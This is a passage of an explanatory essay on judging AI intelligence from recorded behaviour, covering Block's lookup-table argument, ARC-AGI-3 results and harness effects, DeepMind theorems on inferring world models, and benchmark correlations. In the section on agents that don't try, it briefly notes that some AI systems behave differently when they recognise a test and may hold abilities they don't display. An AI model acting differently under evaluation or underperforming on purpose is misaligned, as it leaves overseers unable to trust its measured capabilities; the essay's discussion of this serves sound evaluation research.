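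Interaction alone doesn't rule out a recording, since the environments in Alexander's proof respond to everything the agent does and a recording still succeeds in them. A conversation with a person is harder to prepare for because whoever makes the lookup table can't predict the next question.

### Block's machine

What if somebody did write the complete table? The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used this idea in 1981 to attack the view that intelligence is a matter of outward behaviour. His target was a refined version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In this version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. Block argues roughly as follows:

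1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A large team with enough time could therefore list all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could store the list. After each remark, it would find a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and print the next line.
4. This machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
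5. The machine is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".

He concludes that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He thinks the same is true of a robot with cameras and limbs, because only a finite number of distinguishable sights and sounds can reach it in a finite time.

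Block uses "intelligent" to mean able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than somebody else, but his example still matters for comparisons. If the machine's list contains exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, the two tie in every conversation of up to an hour, whether we average the results, count wins or use one of Alexander's comparators.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. Block rejects the objection that every computer program merely displays its programmers' intelligence. He argues that if programmers build in general methods for learning and solving problems, the machine's solutions are its own. But if his machine makes a pun, somebody on the team had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

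He compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on to the end. He always scores exactly one point out of two, from either a win and a loss or two draws, which is an excellent result against grandmasters. Neither game's record looks suspicious on its own, but anyone who compares the two will see that they are the same game. A longer record of the hour would not help with Block's machine, because Aunt Bertha would have typed the same lines.

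The argument doesn't depend on copying, however. Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the list had come about by cosmic accident, because all it does is search the list. So the fifth premise rests on the judgement that searching a list is too simple to count as thinking. Block admits he can't say much about how rich a process has to be to count.

### Is the machine too big to matter?

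Block estimates the size of the list. He supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The machine could save space by storing only one reply to each possible remark, but the judge can still make about fifty remarks, so the machine would need about $10^{750}$ replies.

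Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, or 16.7 bits a second in total. After $t$ seconds there are $2^{16.7t}$ possible conversations. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each, it can last no longer than

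$$t = \frac{\log_2(\text{number of bits it can store})}{16.7}.$$

| Size of the store | Density | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| The whole universe | One bit per Planck volume | 37 seconds |
| Small enough for a signal from the edge to arrive during the test | One bit per Planck volume | 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius | One bit per Planck volume | 23 seconds |
| One mile in radius | A terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

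A Planck volume is a cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across, and Shieber calls one bit per Planck volume a gross overestimate of storage capacity. More storage would hardly help, because each additional second of conversation requires about 100,000 times as much. A universe ten times as wide would extend the test by only 0.6 seconds.

Block had already answered this kind of objection. His argument is about what the word "intelligence" means, so he needs only a machine that is logically possible. He even suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, which would let the list fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber's calculation doesn't refute that argument, but it does let us rule out a complete list if a machine holds an hour's conversation in our universe, as physicists understand it. This is what we need if we treat a test as evidence. *A New Interpretation of the Turing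 Test* cites the philosopher Moor, who reads the test this way. On his reading, a pass gives good reason to infer intelligence, though later failures can still change our minds.

But the calculation applies only to complete lists. Block also imagines a hybrid that combines a smaller list with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist with about 200 lines of code. If someone typed a sentence containing the word "father", the program might ask what else came to mind about their father. A hybrid could be far smaller than Shieber's limit. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) therefore argues that the table must be exhaustive and must not rely on vaguely imagined tricks. This seems fair, because the more the machine relies on tricks, the less obvious it is that it doesn't think.

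### If only performance counts

Another way to resist Block's argument is to accept that his machine is intelligent. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) proposes judging a system strictly by how it responds to inputs. This rules out the objection that a machine can't be intelligent because it doesn't think the way people do.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia also say that a lookup table can be extremely skilled without any other intelligence. Their definition combines knowledge, planning, speed and learning, and they might reply that a table doesn't learn, but from outside it can seem to. If Aunt Bertha would pick up a new word game halfway through the hour, the table contains her clumsy early moves followed by her better later ones. A tester who measured learning only from replies would give the machine and Aunt Bertha the same mark. Their formula also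 compares the system's internal model of the world with the real world, and they concede that they don't know how to measure its main terms. Under a strict black-box definition, the machine would be as intelligent as Aunt Bertha, at least within the hour and if it replies as fast.

Legg and Hutter accept much the same consequence. On their view, an inner property that improves performance raises an agent's score, and they didn't set out to measure properties that make no difference to performance. Their measure covers environments of unlimited length, so no finite table can copy a learning agent in all of them. But for any agent, some finite table scores at most a thousandth less, because a finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight, and each gives out nearly all of the agent's expected reward within a finite number of rounds. Their position is coherent if we want to know what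 an agent can achieve, but it doesn't answer Block's question of whether the agent thinks.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* takes a third view, that the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, a tester could in principle detect the difference from that behaviour alone.

### Time and money

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, held that the task of intelligence is to keep a search from growing exponentially. A definition of intelligence could therefore require a system to reply sensibly without such a search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the definition now refers to what goes on inside the system. He adds that a version of his machine might qualify if the system only has to postpone exponential growth until the test is over, but that people might not qualify if it has to avoid that growth altogether.

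A tester can at least measure the time and resources an agent uses from outside. The formal definition of an agent leaves them out, because the environment waits for each action however long it takes. Two chess programs that always make the same moves are the same agent by that definition, even if one replies in a second and the other takes a century. Sritriratanarak and Garcia divide the quality of a plan by the time it took to find, so a system that finds a plan in one second gets a thousand times as much credit for planning as one that finds the same plan in a thousand seconds. Someone has to decide whether speed deserves that much weight. Another option is to keep the environment running while the agent thinks, so that slower agents earn less reward.

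Money is harder to compare because we have to decide what to include. In its human tests of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Without the bonuses, that is $12.78 per attempt. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also calculates a figure that includes only the energy a participant's brain uses, priced as electricity. That figure is less than a tenth of a cent per attempt, about 19,000 times lower for the same people playing the same games.

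### How much practice did it take?

A record of a test usually starts when the test starts, so it doesn't show whether an agent is new to the game or has already played ten million rounds. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that we shouldn't call two such agents equally intelligent just because they play equally well. Programmers can build knowledge of a task into a system or train it on so many examples that hardly anything in the test is new to it. With enough of either, the system can reach almost any level of skill at the task, and its score may reflect the programmers' efforts more than its ability to cope with something unfamiliar.

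Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and courses of training, the credit for reaching a given level of skill on one task is

$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much relevant information it received while learning. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the shortest solution to the training examples doesn't provide. If training covers every case in the test, this share is zero and the system gets no credit.

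Suppose two agents reach the same score on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first has prior knowledge of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its efficiency is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second has prior knowledge of 0.5 and experience of 1.0, so its efficiency is 0.6/(0.5 + 1.0) = 0.4. The first agent is five times as efficient, but a record of their scores would not show this difference.

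These numbers are hard to determine. Chollet defines them using Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be calculated exactly and depends on the choice of reference machine. To measure prior knowledge, we would also have to examine the agent before it starts learning. A black-box comparison can't do this, because all agents that haven't acted yet have the same empty record.

ARC Prize controls for some of these differences. Its games rely only on basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as the idea that objects persist. It also counts the actions an agent takes to finish each level, to measure how much experience with the game it needed. For comparison, it tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed a level.

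In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of game levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. The result is strong evidence that the model learns an unfamiliar game from very little play. It doesn't settle whether the model or the human players are more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because action counts leave out what OpenAI's training and the players' earlier lives contributed. They also leave out how much thinking went into each action.

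### When an agent doesn't try

A good score shows that an agent could earn it under the test's conditions, by whatever means, but an agent with a poor score may have the ability and not have displayed it. Block makes the distinction precise by separating dispositions from capacities. We describe a disposition by listing what the system does in response to each input, but to describe a capacity we also have to mention internal states, as in "if it wanted to win and received this input, it would make this move". For example, a machine that can reason well may have been programmed to believe that acting intelligently is against its interest. It then has the capacity to act intelligently without the disposition, and a black-box test measures only the disposition.

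Alan Turing noticed a related problem with his own test. A machine might think and still fail to imitate a person, just as a man who pretended to be a machine would soon give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, though nobody would conclude that he can't think. Turing accepted this limitation and claimed only that a machine that passes deserves credit.

An experimenter can repeat a test with larger rewards, clearer instructions or more time. If the score rises, the first result was too low, but if it stays the same, it still may not be the agent's best. This is partly because the experimenter may not know the agent's goals, though an agent can also want the reward and not work very hard for it. Some AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test, so even many consistent results may show only how they act when tested.

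With some AI models, the user can set the effort, meaning how much the model reasons before it acts. In one series of ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting, 17.5% at its low setting, and 35.2% with reasoning switched off, so less effort doesn't reliably mean a lower score.

### Where does the agent end?

Block mentions a two-way radio with an intelligent person at the other end. The radio gives sensible answers to any question, but the ability to answer belongs to the person. If we seal the radio and the person in one box, the box has that ability. We therefore have to decide what counts as part of the agent before we can say how well it does.

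For an AI model, this means deciding how to treat the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The harness passes on observations, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of the past the model can see. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
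| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The harness accounts for most of the gap between the headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, although the two scores come from different effort settings. At the high setting, changing the harness raises the score from 54.8% to 99.9%. Astra does better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

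The harnesses differed mainly in the model's memory. Astra produces private reasoning before it acts. In the standard harness, it can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep going. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in the Provider Adapter harness and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

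OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this finding.

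If the harness is part of the agent, ARC Prize tested two agents, one with a worse memory. If the agent is the model alone, ARC Prize tested one agent in two environments, one of which hides more of the past. The button presses are the same under either description, so we can't use the record to choose between them.

ARC Prize reports both results because it thinks they answer different questions. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it is better for comparing models. ARC Prize also believes a future AI with human-level general ability should succeed under those conditions. The other harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI objects to the standard harness because it trains and deploys its models to use their earlier reasoning. Giving every model the same interface can therefore handicap some models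 more than others. But if each developer supplies its own memory system, the results depend on the memory systems as well as the models.

Whichever boundary we choose, we have to use it for every agent we compare. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread through the press, including TNW itself. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

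The same issue affects comparisons with people. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and points out that its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Its human baseline therefore doesn't measure how few actions those players would have needed with such tools.

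## Do recorded choices predict behaviour in new environments?

GPT-6 Astra's results in the standard harness were a poor guide to how well it would do in the other one. The experimenter with the crate of boxes has the same problem with every box she hasn't opened. Two sets of theorems, both from Google DeepMind, seem to disagree about whether recorded choices can predict behaviour in a new environment. According to the first, a capable agent's choices reveal how its environment works, but according to the second, two agents can make the same choices for as long as anyone watches, then do opposite things once a single fact about the environment changes.

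### Bets on a sticky door

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider environments with a finite number of states. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability, $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it can eventually reach any state from any other. The environment gives no rewards. Instead, somebody gives the agent a goal, and its choices depend on that goal.

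The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also give the agent a choice, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

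An agent counts as general if, for every goal up to some depth $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent succeeds}).$$

If $\delta$ is 0, the agent is perfect, and if $\delta$ is 0.5, it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. The definition assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or how it works internally. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent approximately determines all the transition probabilities. They call these probabilities a world model, because anyone who has them can simulate the environment.

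The proof asks the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose a robot stands in a hall with a sticky door, which opens on 30% of pushes. The experimenter doesn't know this figure. She tells the robot to do one of two things:

- raise its left arm, then try the door ten times and get through at most $k$ times
- raise its right arm, then try the door ten times and get through more than $k$ times

She repeats the request with different values of $k$ and looks at which arm goes up:

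| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right arm |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right arm |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left arm |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

A perfect robot switches arms at $k = 3$, so she estimates that the door opens on 3 pushes out of 10. She doesn't have to let the robot try the door, because the robot's first move shows which bet it prefers. The estimate is rough, since any true chance between about 26% and 35% leads to the same switch. With 100 tries instead of 10, a perfect robot switches at 30, which narrows the range to 29.6% to 30.6%.

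A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. If $\delta$ is 0.5, it could first raise its left arm at 2, 3 or 4, so her estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. With 100 tries, the same robot has to switch somewhere between 28 and 32. Longer goals can thus make up for a lack of competence. In general, the error of an estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

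A bet on 100 tries has a depth of 201, because each try takes two steps and raising an arm takes one. For this door and a $\delta$ of 0.5, the formula gives an error bound of 0.065, more than three times the largest error that can occur. If an outcome always or never happens, the right-hand side is zero, so the estimate is exact.

Suppose the door opens only once in 1,000 pushes. Even a perfect robot will bet that it never opens, unless the bet covers about 700 pushes or more. An agent can therefore be very good at fairly long goals without knowing that some unlikely things can happen.

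To recover a whole environment, the experimenter has to repeat this for every combination of state, action and outcome. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations. If she halves the range of possible switching points with each question, a bet on 100 tries takes about seven questions, so all 2,000 combinations take about 14,000.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment of exactly this size. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked quite well. With goals of depth up to 100, the average error was 0.156 for the agents with the least training and 0.032 for those with the most. Raising the maximum depth to 600 barely reduced either error, presumably because most of the remaining error came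 from flaws in the agents' own knowledge.

This experiment is a fairly easy test of the procedure. The agents built an explicit model from their experience and used it to plan, so there was certainly a model to recover. The conclusion that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one through training rests on the theorem, not on this experiment.

### What short-sighted agents give away

The theorem applies only to goals with more than one step. Suppose the robot faces two doors, and its only goal is to be outside after a single push. It will pick the door that is more likely to open. Picking the left door shows only that it is at least as likely to open as the right one. Both doors could open 1% of the time or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that perfect choices for goals like this one never narrow down any single transition probability, so an agent that cares only about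 the next step can behave perfectly while knowing almost nothing about its environment.

The experimenter uses the bets to infer the environment from the agent's policy and a set of goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals from the policy and the environment. She doesn't have to guess what the agent wants, because she sets the goals herself and an agent that ignored them wouldn't count as general.

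She may also want to know what the robot believes, whether or not it is true. If it wrongly believes that the door opens 60% of the time, it will switch arms at 6. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model of the environment, provided the agent chooses well according to that model.

But the theorem does not show how the agent uses this information. A lookup table with a good first move for every goal would contain a world model in the same sense, although it never plans. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the same claim for agents that see only part of the state.

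With a complete set of transition probabilities, the experimenter can work out good ways to pursue any new goal in the same environment. A nearly perfect agent will do about as well as she calculates, so she can predict roughly how well it will perform on new goals there.

### New goals are easier than new environments

An agent needs more knowledge to handle a change in the environment itself. Suppose two lamps always light up together. An agent can predict when they will be on without knowing which one powers the other, but it needs to know this to predict what happens when somebody unscrews one of them.

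Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study this kind of change. In their theorem, the agent is told what has changed and makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk. If it would still choose well after every change in a large class, its choices are enough to work out which variables affect which others and how strongly, including variables it can't observe. The proof again relies on a switching point, found by varying the proportions in which two changes are mixed until the best decision flips.

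The result holds for nearly all environments, and if the agent is slightly imperfect, the estimates are only slightly wrong, though weak causal links may be missing from them. But the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, which is a demanding requirement. The result also doesn't help anyone predict the agent's choices, because it takes those choices as given.

### Same record, opposite prescriptions

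Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start where the experimenter usually does, with a record from one environment. For each decision, it contains the circumstances, what the agent did, and what happened, including the reward. The agent has tried every decision often enough for the record to show its typical effects. Bellot and colleagues then make two assumptions about the agent:

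1. It makes the decision with the highest expected reward, according to its own beliefs about what causes what.
2. These beliefs correctly predict the effects of every decision in the environment where the record comes from. They call this grounding.

In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type:

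| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A? | Recovers with B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Now it has to treat people who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The record shows what happens to types 1 and 4 at that level, because they were already there. It doesn't show how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that fit the record perfectly and fill this gap differently:

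| | A works for | B works for | The AI prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the record | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% | A |

The experimenter could not learn which AI she has from any amount of further data from the old environment, but the record does limit the AI's estimate of B's lead over A. Among the 40% of patients who were already at level 1, B worked for everyone and A for half, which gives B a lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The remaining 60% might all recover with B and none with A, or the reverse, so they can raise or lower that lead by up to 0.6. The AI's estimate must therefore be between −0.4 and 0.8.

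If she knows nothing else about the individual patients, she can rule out A exactly when

$$P_B(z, \text{recovery}) - P_A(z, \text{recovery}) > 1 - P(z),$$

where $z$ is the new condition, $P(z)$ is the share of recorded patients who were already in it, and the other two terms are the shares who were in it and recovered. In other words, B's lead among the patients already in the new condition has to be larger than the share of patients who weren't in it. In the example, 0.2 is less than 0.6, so she can't rule out A. If 80% of the patients had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates at that level, the lead would be 0.4 and the remaining share 0.2. She could then be sure that the AI would prescribe B.

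As common sense suggests, a record predicts behaviour in a new situation to the extent that the situation resembles those already recorded. The theorem also shows that one can't do better without further assumptions, because whenever the inequality fails, there are two possible agents with the same record that choose differently in the new situation.

Records from several environments can narrow the possible range for B's lead. If the AI knows that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed but not how, the experimenter can't rule out any decision, however much data she has. Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions about the AI. If its beliefs about the old environment can be off by up to 0.1, the range widens from −0.4 to 0.8 out to −0.55 to 0.88. If it aims at its own idea of health, and at least 90% of recovered patients count as healthy by that standard, the range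 is −0.64 to 0.82. If there is no known link between that idea and actual recovery, the experimenter can't use the record to narrow the range at all.

Some beliefs cannot be inferred from any record of choices. Suppose we call a decision fair if the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour can never show that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

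### Why both results can be true

The robot's bets reveal a lot because the experimenter can ask about any goal, but all her questions are about the same environment. The two medical AIs agree completely about what A and B do in the old environment, so they would accept the same bets on A and B there, however many she offered.

She could tell the two AIs apart by asking each to bet on whether B will work for more than $k$ of ten patients who take the second drug. As $k$ increases, the first AI switches from betting yes to betting no at 8, and the second at 4. This test works only if she thinks of the question and the AIs answer according to their beliefs. The answers are part of each AI's policy, but a record of its past prescriptions doesn't contain them.

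Both methods require her to know something about the environment, though not how it works. To offer bets, she needs names for its states and actions, and she has to assume that there are finitely many states and that the probabilities stay fixed. She also needs some idea of $\delta$. If she lets the robot play and it wins at least half of its bets at every $k$, its $\delta$ for those bets is at most 0.5, because no agent can win more than all of them. By then, however, she has watched the robot try the door hundreds of times and could have counted how often the door opened instead.

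To use the method of Bellot and colleagues, she needs a record of the relevant circumstances and the reward, and she has to know which of them will change and to what. She doesn't need to ask the agent anything. A list of total scores isn't enough for either method.

### Does a good score on one test predict a good score on another?

People who choose between AI models usually have only the scores, so they rely on past correlations. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 15 benchmarks, using pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields, such as mathematics and programming.

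If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, these correlations mean that the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on another about 80% of the time when the benchmarks are in the same field, and about 75% of the time when they are in different fields. A mathematics test therefore predicts which model programs better almost as well as another programming test would.

The figures are shaky. Epoch AI warns that they rest on few observations and that the models with scores on both benchmarks aren't a random selection. Release dates can also produce a high correlation, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost anything. Suppose five new models all beat five old ones on both tests, but within each generation the rankings on the two tests are unrelated. The rank correlation would still average 0.76, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between two new models.

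Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks in BBH, a collection of difficult language problems. Subtracting the part of each score that model size would predict lowered the average to 0.48, and made the correlation slightly negative for some pairs of tasks. Size therefore explains only part of the agreement between tasks.

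Even tests of the same subject rank models differently. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 to 0.71 between AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and other mathematics benchmarks. The correlation is Kendall's tau, which compares how two tests order each pair of models, so AIME and the other benchmarks order roughly 15% to 19% of pairs differently.

The clearest failure is in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of models for Basque. Scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation of more than 0.80 with the preferences of people who used the models in Basque. Scores on Spanish benchmarks had, on average, no correlation with those preferences, and scores on some English and Spanish benchmarks were strongly negatively correlated with them. The models that were better at Basque were often worse at other languages. Someone who picked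 a model by its score on one of the negatively correlated benchmarks could easily have ended up with one of the worst for Basque.

A low correlation may also result from the scoring method. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.98 between inflecting words and defining them, while news summaries had the weakest correlations with the other tasks. The likely cause is ROUGE, an automatic method that scores a summary by how much of its wording matches a reference text, so a good summary in different words gets a poor score.

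Researchers don't agree on how many abilities lie behind these scores. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and others found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one in the same year. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found a strong general dimension alongside the weaker "Claudiness" one, and asked whether the general one is "deep" or "contingent". A deep dimension would reflect a single underlying ability that makes models good at many different tasks, whereas a contingent one might appear only because developers keep working on all the skills involved.

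Both explanations fit the existing scores, much as both sets of beliefs fit the medical AI's record. They differ on what would happen if a developer stopped working on some of the skills. Anthropic may have provided a small example of this, since it apparently wants Claude's skills to be as uneven as they are.
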